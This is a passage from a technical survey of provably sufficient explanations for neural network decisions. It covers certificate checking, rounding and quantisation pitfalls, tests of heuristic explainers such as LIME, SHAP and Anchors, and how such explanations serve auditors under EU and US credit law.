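More recent work connects such checkers to larger systems. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks in the theorem prover Lean and checks certificates from bound-propagation tools against the same definition. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a tool called Vehicle to pass properties proved by an outside verifier to Imandra as axioms, which Imandra accepts without checking. Importing the proofs as well, so that the Imandra checker can test them, remains future work.

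Experience with general-purpose solvers suggests that the effort is worthwhile. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to build verified checkers and found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3. One test version of his own checker, with its exit commands swapped, passed formal verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. It therefore makes sense to test a checker on a broken certificate too. In the first leaf above, changing the vector to (−1, −0.25, 1) removes the contradiction, so a working checker must reject it.

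### A correct proof about the wrong thing

Philipp also found a solver whose valid proofs refuted a different problem from the one it had received. When verifying a neural network, the problem can likewise change at several points between the deployed system and the proof.

The verifier may change the query before it starts recording the proof. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou simplified each query first, and the proof did not cover that step. A careful checker builds its own query from the model file, the input, the kept features and the allowed region, and compares it with the root of the proof.

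Floating-point rounding can cause problems in both the verifier and the deployed network. In the verifier, it can produce a false "proved" answer. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for such errors and found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. An exact proof checker guards against rounding in the verifier but not in the deployed network, because the proof describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's operations and behave differently in deployment, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

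A small addition to the three-feature network shows how this can work. Let d = 1 − (100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000), and subtract 3·d from the score m. In exact arithmetic, d is 0 and the score doesn't change. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so a computer that works from left to right loses the 1 and gets d = 1. The score at (1, 1, 1) then falls from 2.6 to −0.4, which changes the answer to "no". A computer that cancels the two large numbers first still gets "yes".

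Networks trained in good faith are unlikely to contain such a trap, and a safety margin accounts for ordinary rounding errors. For example, if the deployed score always differs from the exact one by less than 0.001, the query can use m ≤ 0.001 instead of m ≤ 0. A margin does not protect an auditor from a supplier who built the network to mislead.

Converting the model to another format can also change it. Verifiers usually read an exported copy, and George and colleagues warn that an export made by recording one run can miss parts of the program that depend on the input. Other common faults include a different padding rule at the edges of an image, a different order of the input's dimensions, and a layer left in training mode. The copy still runs, so these faults are easy to overlook. Comparing the two versions on many inputs, including every counterexample, catches some of these errors but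 can't rule out others.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, creates a different network. Suppose the constant 0.4 in the three-feature network were 0.9. The lowest score with x3 = 1 would be 0.1, so {3} would still be sufficient. Storing the weights in steps of 0.25 rounds 0.9 up to 1, and (0, 0, 1) then scores 0, which is a "no", so {3} is no longer sufficient. The verifier should therefore analyse the quantised network if that is the one in use.

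The certificate also doesn't cover code that runs before the network. If a loan system rescales income using last year's minimum and maximum but the explanation used this year's, the proof is about a different applicant. A proof about one version of the model doesn't apply to the next, but rechecking an old explanation after an update takes less computation than finding a new one, because it needs only one run of the network for each counterexample and one sufficiency query. After a small change in the weights, the old Farkas vectors may still give contradictions.

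### The record to keep

Philipp attaches a "trust manifest" to each program, a list of everything that a user must still take on trust, and a separate tool compares part of the list with the code. An explanation needs a similar record. It should identify the model by its hash, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. For the explanation {3}, the record could look like this:

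| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | hashes of the deployed model, the verified copy and the preprocessing code; numerical precision |
| Input and class | (1, 1, 1), "yes" |
| Kept features | {3} |
| Allowed region | features 1 and 2 each range from 0 to 1 |
| Input constraints | none |
| Traversal order | 1, 2, 3, from lowest to highest sensitivity |
| Verifier | name, version, settings and time limit |
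| Timeouts | none |
| Counterexamples | feature 3: (1, 0, 0), m = −0.65 |
| Proof | (1, −0.25, 1) if x1 ≥ x2; (1, 0, 1) if x1 ≤ x2 |
| Still trusted | the proof checker, the file conversion and the deployed system's arithmetic |

The traversal order is not needed to check the proof, but it shows how the publisher arrived at this explanation rather than {1, 2}. A proof with hundreds of thousands of vectors may be too large to send with every decision. In that case, the publisher can store it separately and put its hash in the record, so an auditor who later asks for the proof can confirm that it is the original.

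## How heuristic explanations fare against the verifier

Most people explain a neural network's decision with heuristic tools rather than a verifier. These tools run the network on altered copies of the input or compute its gradients, and often finish within seconds. A verifier can check whether the features a tool selects are sufficient, but this test is fair only for tools presented as finding sufficient features.

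### Four tools and the questions they answer

Gradient saliency identifies the features that would change the score fastest if they moved slightly. LIME alters the input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that imitates the network near the original input. It then uses the simple model's weights as the explanation.

SHAP uses Shapley values to measure how much each feature contributes to the output on average. It assigns each set of features a value, the network's expected output when those features keep their actual values and the others vary at random. A feature's score is the average change in this value when the feature is added to a set, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. According to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), these are the only scores that satisfy a certain list of properties,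 one of which is that they add up to the difference between the actual output and the expected output with nothing fixed. In the three-feature network at (1, 1, 1), "yes" has a probability of 76.3 per cent when all features vary uniformly and 100 per cent when all are fixed. The difference is 23.7 percentage points, of which the Shapley values assign about 5.8 to feature 1, 8.0 to feature 2 and 10.0 to feature 3.

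Anchors searches for a set that is sufficient in the probabilistic sense described earlier. It uses sampling to estimate the set's precision, which is the share of completions that keep the class. An early version, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), searches for the shortest rule with high precision. In the later version described in *MAnchors* (2025), the rule must reach a precision τ with probability at least 1 − δ and should apply to as many inputs as possible.

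Only Anchors is designed to find sufficient sets, and it guarantees sufficiency only for most completions. Readers can easily mistake the top features from LIME, SHAP or saliency for a sufficient set, and testing those features shows the consequences of that mistake. Wu and colleagues imagine a skin-disease model that gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions but different skin tones. An explanation that listed only the lesions would hide this bias.

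### Anchors on images

In the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues computed Anchors explanations for 100 MNIST digits and 100 GTSRB traffic signs. They kept each explanation's pixels, replaced the rest with parts of other images from the same dataset, and counted an explanation as robust only if the predicted class stayed the same after every replacement.

| Images | 10 replacements | 100 replacements | 500 replacements | 1,000 replacements |
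|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85% | 52% | 40% | 37% |
| GTSRB | 72% | 23% | 16% | 15% |

In one failure, the network classified a "keep right" sign with a new background as "yield" with 99.92 per cent confidence.

These results show that most of the explanations are not strictly sufficient, but they do not show that Anchors missed its precision target, which is 95 per cent by default. An explanation with exactly that precision would hold for all of 100 replacements less than 1 per cent of the time. Even one with a precision of 99.9 per cent would hold for all of 1,000 replacements only about 37 per cent of the time.

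The comparison with VeriX itself is less fair:

| Method | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: time (s) | GTSRB: pixels | GTSRB: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

VeriX gives smaller explanations than Anchors but takes much longer. The paper reports 100 per cent robustness for VeriX based on its proofs, but these cover only changes of at most 5 per cent of the brightness range on MNIST and 0.5 per cent on GTSRB. The replacement test can make much larger changes, such as turning a black pixel white. VeriX's explanations were not put through that test and might well fail it. A fairer comparison would apply the same test to both tools' explanations, for example by using the verifier to check whether the Anchors sets are sufficient at 5 per cent.

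A later experiment shows that the share of heuristic explanations that pass as sufficient depends heavily on the test. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, tested Anchors explanations of MNIST digits in three ways. The predicted class stayed the same for 97.5 per cent of the explanations under an adversarial attack that could change each free pixel (one outside the explanation) by up to 0.12, for 91.1 per cent when the free pixels took random values, and for only 16.1 per cent when they were all set to zero. An unrestricted explanation must guarantee the class for every setting of the free pixels, including all zeros, so one run of the network per image was enough to refute about 84 per cent of these explanations in the unrestricted sense.

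### Counting the completions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked the precision that Anchors reports by counting the completions that keep the class. They did this for binarized neural networks, which translate exactly into Boolean formulas. They wrote the network, the explanation and the set of allowed inputs as one formula, then used an approximate model counter, which estimates how many assignments make a formula true.

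They explained 300 decisions for each of three datasets, with a target precision of 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The counts were lower:

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the Adult income dataset, a reported 0.99 corresponded to a true share of about 0.65. "Nearby" inputs differ from the original in at most half of the free features. The counter's formal guarantee allows each count to be wrong by a factor of 1.8, but Narodytska and colleagues cite tests in which its typical error was about 4 per cent.

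Part of the gap probably arises because the count treats every combination of feature values as equally likely, while Anchors normally samples tabular features from the data, where many combinations are rare or absent. The published figures do not separate this effect from errors in Anchors' estimate.

However, Anchors can miss its target even with realistic completions. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) trained a generative model of MNIST images and used it to fill in the free pixels for a classifier that separates "3" from "5". The Anchors explanations still fell well short of their 0.95 target. Anchors also took longer, at 454 seconds per explanation against 347 for the paper's own method on 16 threads.

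### Validating and repairing an explanation

One solver query is enough to check whether a heuristic explanation is strictly sufficient. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) presents a tool that does this for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. The procedure would be the same for a neural network, with a verifier in place of the solver.

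Their introductory example classifies animals using seven trees, each of which tests one feature: tail, feathers, six legs, fins, backbone, milk or venom. For a pitviper, Anchors explained the answer "reptile" by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also matches this description, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. None of the trees uses hair or teeth. These features can still appear informative when a tool samples realistic animals, because they correlate with features that the model does use.

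If the solver finds a counterexample, the tool repairs the explanation with the usual deletion procedure. It tests the features outside the heuristic explanation first, so that those inside it are more likely to stay. For the pitviper, the repaired explanation is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. With these values fixed, "reptile" scores at least −0.0445 and no other class scores more than −0.0537. If the heuristic explanation is already sufficient, the tool tries to remove features from it.

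Ignatiev and colleagues tested every distinct row of five datasets, using models with 50 trees per class:

| Dataset (features) | LIME, not sufficient | Anchors, not sufficient | Anchors, average size | Average size after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (9) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (15) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (11) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
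| german (21) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

On the lending dataset, 97 per cent of the Anchors explanations were both sufficient and subset-minimal, so a heuristic can find the same kind of explanation as a solver. On german, a credit dataset, almost none were sufficient. They were misleadingly short, since even the smallest sufficient explanations averaged 6.3 features.

LIME appears to do better than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but the setup favored LIME. LIME's user must specify how many features to return, and Ignatiev and colleagues set this number to the size of a subset-minimal explanation that their own tool had already computed. LIME's feature sets were therefore usually larger than those from Anchors. The test also counted any combination of feature values as a possible input, so some of the counterexamples may describe people who could not exist.

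Average validation times ranged from 0.05 to 1.33 seconds, so for models of this size there is little reason to publish a heuristic explanation as sufficient without checking it.

### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP isn't meant to find sufficient sets, but people use its scores to decide which features matter. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that the scores are misleading even when computed exactly. They call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it appears in no subset-minimal explanation, and show that such a feature can receive the highest score.

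A two-feature model from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, makes the point with little arithmetic:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

At (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees the output 1 and fixing x2 does not, so {1} is the only subset-minimal explanation. The expected output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 1.25 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Averaging over the two orders gives:

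feature 1: ½·(1 − 0.75) + ½·(1 − 1.25) = 0

feature 2: ½·(1.25 − 0.75) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that settles the output gets nothing, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked how often irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones by computing exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four true-or-false features. In 61.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9 per cent an irrelevant feature had the highest score of all. Each function has 16 inputs, so the rates for individual decisions are lower. By Marques-Silva and Huang's counts, the first problem affects about 10 per cent of all decisions and the second about 0.16 per cent.

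SHAP's creators don't seem to have published a direct reply, but they could answer from the definition. The Shapley values correctly divide the 0.25 by which the output at (1, 1) exceeds the average. Feature 2 gets credit because x2 = 1 raises the expected output when x1 is unknown. A Shapley value is guaranteed to be zero only for a feature that never changes the expected output when added to a set of known features, and feature 2 sometimes does. The two sides therefore define a feature without influence differently. Chen and colleagues, including SHAP's creators, had already argued in a 2020 paper on correlated features that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the application.

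Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate some objections, including that the signs of the scores might explain the odd rankings. In their main example, the output is 1 if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and otherwise 0. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the only subset-minimal explanation of the output 0 is {2, 3, 4}. Feature 1 scores 0.172 and the others score −0.120 each, so one could read feature 1 as pushing towards the output 1. They reply that feature 1 plays no role in changing the prediction either, since changing any one of the other features is enough.

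That reply goes too far, because changing the other features can produce a 1 only when x1 = 0. The Shapley value reflects this dependence, which the sufficient explanation omits. But someone who wants to know which values guarantee the 0 should ignore the Shapley ranking.

Another possible objection is that different definitions of Shapley values exist. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that it uses the established one. The critics have since proposed their own replacement, which keeps Shapley's formula but uses the logical definition of an explanation to assign a value to each set of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) stresses that Shapley values remain important, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends giving up existing SHAP implementations in high-stakes uses but keeping the formula.

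In a simple version, a set has value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. An irrelevant feature then always scores 0, because any feature that turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one belongs to some subset-minimal explanation. In the two-feature model, the scores become 1 and 0. In the three-feature network, feature 3 gets 2/3, and features 1 and 2 get 1/6 each.

These scores are hard to compute exactly, since the calculation may have to check whether each of a huge number of feature sets is sufficient. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that a better algorithm cannot remove this difficulty in general. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so any score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others must also be hard to compute.

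### Networks that explain themselves

Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to produce an explanation along with each decision. The network has a second output, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the explanation S consists of the features whose number is at least 0.5. During training, the network processes each input twice, first as it is and then with the features outside S replaced. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

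L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred penalises wrong predictions on the original input. L_faith penalises a different prediction on the altered input, which pushes S towards sufficiency. L_card is the sum of the numbers in the second output, which pushes S to be small. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms. The replaced features can take a fixed value, random values or the values that an adversarial attack finds most damaging.

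The next table shows results for training with attacks that could change each free pixel by up to 0.12. "Survived" is the share of explanations for which such an attack failed to change the class. SIS is another heuristic that searches for small sufficient sets.

| Method | MNIST: size / survived | CIFAR-10: size / survived | ImageNet: size / survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.5% / 80.9% |
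| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.2% / 77.3% |

The self-explaining networks needed well under a millisecond per explanation, while Anchors took about two minutes on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

On text, the explanations were larger than those from Anchors but more reliable. For a dataset of sentence pairs, they kept 39 per cent of the words on average, and 95.9 per cent of the explanations preserved the answer when a neutral mask replaced the other words. Explanations from Anchors kept 10 per cent of the words, and 40.2 per cent of them preserved the answer.

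None of these percentages proves that an explanation is sufficient. The attacks refuted about one in five ImageNet explanations at that radius and left the rest undecided. The loss encourages sufficiency during training, but nothing enforces it when the network explains a new input.

The comparison also involves different networks, since Anchors and SIS explained ordinary networks rather than the self-explaining one. On MNIST, the self-explaining network's explanations kept about 11 of 784 pixels. Training against attacks on nearly all the pixels makes a network more robust, whichever pixels it chooses as the explanation. If the network had become robust to changes of 0.12 in every pixel, an explanation with no pixels would pass the same test. Attacking the network with no pixels fixed would show how much the chosen pixels contribute, but the published tables do not include that control.

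### Combining a heuristic with a verifier

A heuristic can make a formal explanation faster to compute or smaller without weakening its guarantee. For example, as in earlier sections, the heuristic can set the traversal order while the verifier determines which features become free. In the three-feature network, the Shapley values and the sensitivity scores both give the order 1, 2, 3.

The heuristic's explanation can also serve as the first candidate. If the verifier confirms that it is sufficient, that one call frees every feature outside it. An Anchors explanation of 495 MNIST pixels that passed would free the other 289 at once, and the deletion procedure would have to test only the 495.

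If the verifier refutes a heuristic's explanation, the repair may discard that explanation entirely. Suppose Anchors with a target of 0.9 returns {1} for the three-feature network, since 91.55 per cent of completions keep the "yes". The verifier refutes this with the counterexample (1, 0, 0). Repairing it in the order 2, 3, 1 frees feature 2, keeps feature 3 and then frees feature 1, leaving {3}. The order 3, 2, 1 also tests feature 1 last but keeps it, giving {1, 2}.

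The explanations from a self-explaining network could be checked the same way. The MNIST network may be small enough for a complete verifier. The ImageNet network, a 50-layer ResNet, is far larger than the networks for which the methods in earlier sections have proved subset-minimality, so for now an attack can refute its explanations, but a verifier is unlikely to prove them sufficient.

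## Whether the guarantee makes decisions easier to audit

Applicants, internal auditors and regulators want different things from an explanation. A loan applicant wants to know whether a refusal rests on an error and what would have led to approval. An internal auditor has the model and looks for faults before a customer or a court finds them. A regulator has to judge thousands of decisions, often starting from documents the bank supplied. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's point that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used.

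How useful a sufficient explanation is depends on what the recipient has to do next.

### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's highest court interpreted this phrase in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated assessment, though her credit score was good.

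According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to add how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible.

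A sufficient explanation would probably not meet this duty on its own. At (1, 1, 1), the three-feature network uses all three features, but an applicant who received only the explanation {3} would not learn that it used the other two. Adding a list of all the inputs would fix this. Explaining how different data would have changed the decision requires a contrastive explanation, since a sufficient one describes changes that make no difference. A proof of sufficiency has the same weakness as the bare algorithm, so it is more useful to an authority than to the applicant.

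Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the provision applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision significantly affects someone who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The kept features are reasonable candidates for the main elements, but they don't show the system's role, such as whether an employee could overrule the network, because the guarantee concerns only the network's output.

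It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86 yet. By its wording, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several parts of the Act but did not change Article 86. It did postpone the rules on which systems count as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules start on 2 December 2027. An organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

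In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons for a refusal of credit. A lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule says that the reasons must be factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

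A short sufficient explanation fits this format fairly well, but many are not short. For the boosted-tree models that Ignatiev and colleagues trained on a German credit dataset, even the smallest sufficient explanations averaged 6.3 features. The explanation also doesn't rank its features, so a lender would need another method to pick the principal ones, and those alone would no longer guarantee the refusal. Input constraints can also make a feature sufficient even though the network never uses it, and a lender that reported this feature would be naming a factor it had not scored.

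### A claim that one case can refute

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that income was the most important factor in a refusal. No single case could prove this wrong. If the bank instead says that the applicant's income and debt guaranteed the refusal, one approved applicant with the same income and debt would disprove that claim. Darwiche and Hirth prove that, in general, two decisions that share a sufficient reason must be the same.

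An auditor can use this rule without access to the model by searching a log of past decisions for people who match an explanation's kept features but received the opposite decision. Any such case shows that the explanation is false or that the bank did not use the same model for both people.

An auditor can also look for explanations that contradict each other. If one explains a "yes" and another explains a "no", they must give different values to at least one feature that both keep, because otherwise some input would match both. In the three-feature network, the input (0, 0, 0) gets a "no", and its subset-minimal explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Suppose a supplier publishes {2, 3} for this "no" and falsely claims that {1} explains the "yes" at (1, 1, 1). The two sets share no feature, and the input (1, 0, 0) matches both, so an auditor can tell without running the network that one of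 the claims is false.

These checks work best when the free features may take any value. If those features can vary only within a small radius, two explanations conflict only if the regions they cover overlap. Few applicants have the same income to the nearest euro, so a false explanation that fixes an exact income may go undetected because nobody in the log matches it. Explanations that give a range of incomes would match more people.

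The guarantee also helps someone who finds a mistake in their data. Correcting a free feature cannot change the network's answer, provided that the correct value lies within the range the proof covers, but correcting a kept feature might change it. A bank could use this to decide which corrections require a new decision, though the person may have a right to correct the data in any case.

An auditor who fails to refute an explanation has not proved it. Proving it requires the model, or at least a certificate that the auditor can check against the model's weights, and companies often regard the model and its weights as trade secrets. In its ruling on credit assessments, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also held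 that national law may not impose a blanket ban on access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

Regulators have other ways to examine a system. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order operators to give it access to the systems it supervises and to explain them, and it can appoint outside auditors. For other systems, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. The applicant has none of these powers, so the proof is useful to them only if someone with access to the system has checked it.

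### Testing for bias

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or ethnicity, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its subset-minimal explanations, which they call "sufficient reasons", contains at least one protected feature.

One example of the test is a college that admits applicants who have high grades and either passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features. Bob, a man from a rich hometown, has high grades but failed the exam. His admission has two sufficient reasons, "high grades and male" and "high grades and rich hometown". Both contain a protected feature, though not the same one, so his admission is biased. Nancy has the same grades and also failed the exam, but the college rejects her because she is a woman from a poorer town.

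A classifier admits Lisa, who has high grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons for the decision are "high grades and passed the exam" and "high grades and rich hometown". The decision is unbiased because the first reason contains no protected feature. But the classifier is biased, meaning that it makes a biased decision about someone else, because the second reason includes hometown, which is protected. For example, it admits Heather but rejects Nancy, who differs from Heather only in not having a rich hometown.

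Applying the test by listing every explanation is often impractical, because a decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons (*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, 2020). Darwiche and Hirth instead compile the classifier into a special kind of logical circuit and derive the answer from that. For a neural network, the circuit may be too large to build.

A single verifier query gives the same answer for one decision. The verifier holds every unprotected feature at its actual value, lets all the protected ones vary, and searches for an input that the network classifies differently. If the query is UNSAT, the unprotected features are sufficient, so some subset-minimal explanation contains only unprotected features. If it is SAT, no set of unprotected features is sufficient, so every explanation contains a protected feature. The query is usually easy to solve because very few features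 vary.

Suppose feature 1 is protected in the three-feature network. The explanation {1, 2} contains it, which might lead an auditor to think that the "yes" at (1, 1, 1) is biased. But freeing feature 1 alone leaves m at 1.6 or more, so the decision is unbiased. Reading one explanation answers only one of the auditor's two questions, and which one depends on the explanation:

| Evidence | Is this decision biased? | Is the network biased for some input? |
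|---|---|---|
| Explanation {3} | no | not settled |
| Explanation {1, 2} | not settled | yes |
| Query that frees only feature 1 | no | not settled |

The explanation {1, 2} also provides an example of the network's bias. The counterexample for feature 1 is (0, 1, 0), which gets a "no". Restoring x1 to 1 gives (1, 1, 0), which matches the explanation and so gets a "yes". These two inputs differ only in the protected feature. The same step works for any kept feature with a counterexample, because restoring that feature always produces an input that the explanation covers. The step takes one run of the network and gives the auditor a pair of cases to show the bank.

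This inference can fail if the explanation relies on an input constraint, because restoring the feature may produce an input that the constraint forbids. With the rule x3 ≥ x1, {1} was a subset-minimal explanation even for a version of the network that ignored feature 1. An auditor should therefore run bias tests on explanations computed without constraints, then check whether the pair of inputs describes people who could exist.

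If several features are protected, the query must free them together. Suppose features 1 and 3 are protected. Freeing feature 1 alone leaves m at 1.6 or more, and freeing feature 3 alone leaves it at 0.6 or more. But changing both to 0 gives (0, 1, 0), which gets a "no", so the decision is biased even though neither single-feature test detects it.

To test the whole network at once, a verifier can analyse two copies of it and search for a pair of inputs that agree on every unprotected feature but get different answers. An UNSAT result would prove that no decision is biased in this sense, which is far more than a collection of explanations usually proves. This proof is much harder to obtain because the query has twice as many ReLUs and every feature can vary.

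None of these tests detects a proxy unless someone declares it protected. If a network relies on a postcode that reveals an applicant's ethnicity but doesn't receive ethnicity itself, there is no ethnicity input to free, so the network passes. Darwiche and Hirth list postcodes as an example of a protected feature, and they note that a feature may become protected after the classifier is designed. But when many features each reveal a little about ethnicity, freeing all of them may flip almost every decision, including those made on legitimate grounds.

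An auditor then has to compare outcomes between groups, which requires data on who belongs to which group. In 2026 the European Union added an article to the AI Act that lets organisations process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. The single-decision query needs no data about other people, but it resolves only the narrower question about protected inputs.

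### Who chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, the explainer can exploit explanations computed after a decision, such as those from LIME and SHAP. Several such explanations are available for the same decision, and a bank that has to justify a refusal has an interest in giving the one that looks best.

If the bank must prove its explanation, it can't give a false one, but it can still choose among the true ones. There can be many of these. Shih and colleagues found 30 for one member of Congress. As earlier sections showed, the bank can influence which explanation it gets by choosing the traversal order, without making any false statement.

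A regulator could take the choice away from the bank by fixing the order for everyone, with protected characteristics last, or by drawing it at random after the bank has submitted its model. Requiring a smallest explanation would narrow the choice further, but finding one often takes a great deal of computation, and several explanations may tie for smallest.

Another reply is to publish all the explanations in one statement, which Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason for a decision. The decision about Greg, the college applicant from the first section, has two sufficient reasons. Its complete reason is that he passed the entrance exam and either had applied before or had work experience. For the "yes" at (1, 1, 1), the complete reason is "x3 is 1, or x1 and x2 are both 1". This leaves nothing to select, but the statement would be too long to be practical for most images.

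A shorter alternative is to list only the features that appear in every explanation. A feature appears in every explanation exactly when changing it alone can change the answer, so finding these features takes one query per feature. The list can be misleadingly short. At (1, 1, 1) it is empty, although changing features 1 and 3 together flips the answer.

The most reliable way to prevent a bank from choosing which explanation to present is for the auditor to specify the queries. To check whether sex affected a refusal, the auditor can use the verifier to test whether changing the applicant's recorded sex, with every other input fixed, would change the decision. Searching for an explanation is more useful when the auditor does not yet know what to look for.

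### Justification and what the applicant can change

If a network refuses everyone from one postcode, the postcode alone guarantees refusal, so it is a sufficient explanation for each of those decisions. The proof does not show that the rule is fair or accurate, but the explanation is still valuable because it reveals the rule plainly enough for anyone to object to it.

A sufficient explanation may not reveal a less obvious rule. If income and debt guarantee a refusal, a reader cannot tell whether the applicant missed the threshold by €10 or €10,000, because the explanation covers only the applicant's exact income and debt. To judge whether the bank's standard is reasonable, the reader needs to know the income and debt levels at which the decision changes.

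The applicant also needs to know the threshold. A sufficient explanation of a refusal guarantees that any change that reverses the decision must involve at least one of the features it keeps. It does not identify which one, or show whether changing that feature alone would be enough.

For example, the "no" for input (0, 0, 0) has the explanation {2, 3}, so an applicant might try to raise feature 2. Raising it alone would not change the answer, because m stays at −0.4 for every value of x2 when the other features are 0. The answer does change to "yes" if the applicant raises feature 3 above 0.7, or raises features 1 and 2 together to 1. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {3} and {1, 2}, and they are more useful to the applicant than the explanation.

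Wu and colleagues call VeriX's counterexamples counterfactual explanations because each one shows a way to change the prediction. But a counterexample may change many free features along with the kept one. In the last example, the counterexample for feature 2 could be (1, 1, 0), which also changes feature 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable radius can make the changes realistic, but a radius does not rule out a counterexample in which an applicant becomes two years younger.

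A better query takes the applicant's situation into account. The verifier can hold age and past defaults fixed, vary only what the applicant could change, and search for an approval. A further search can find the smallest change that would lead to approval, which gives the applicant a goal. This comes closest to what the EU court said might be appropriate, which is telling people how different data would have changed the decision.

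If the query finds no approval, the applicant cannot reverse the refusal. A sufficient explanation can show this too. Suppose the applicant at (0, 0, 0) can change only feature 2. The explanation {1, 3} contains only features that the applicant cannot change, which proves that nothing the applicant does will produce a "yes" from this model. A regulator may care more about a high share of such refusals than about the reasons for any one of them.

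Darwiche and Hirth also show how to turn a proof into a sentence that an applicant can follow. Jackie, another college applicant, has work experience but low grades and failed the entrance exam. If she asks whether high grades would have helped, the college can give an answer in which both parts are provable: it would have rejected her even with high grades, because she did not pass the exam.

### Whether people understand the explanations

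No published user study appears to test whether provably sufficient explanations help people audit decisions. Most papers instead measure an explanation's quality by the number of features it contains. In the VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether size is the right measure and suggest assessments with human participants as future work.

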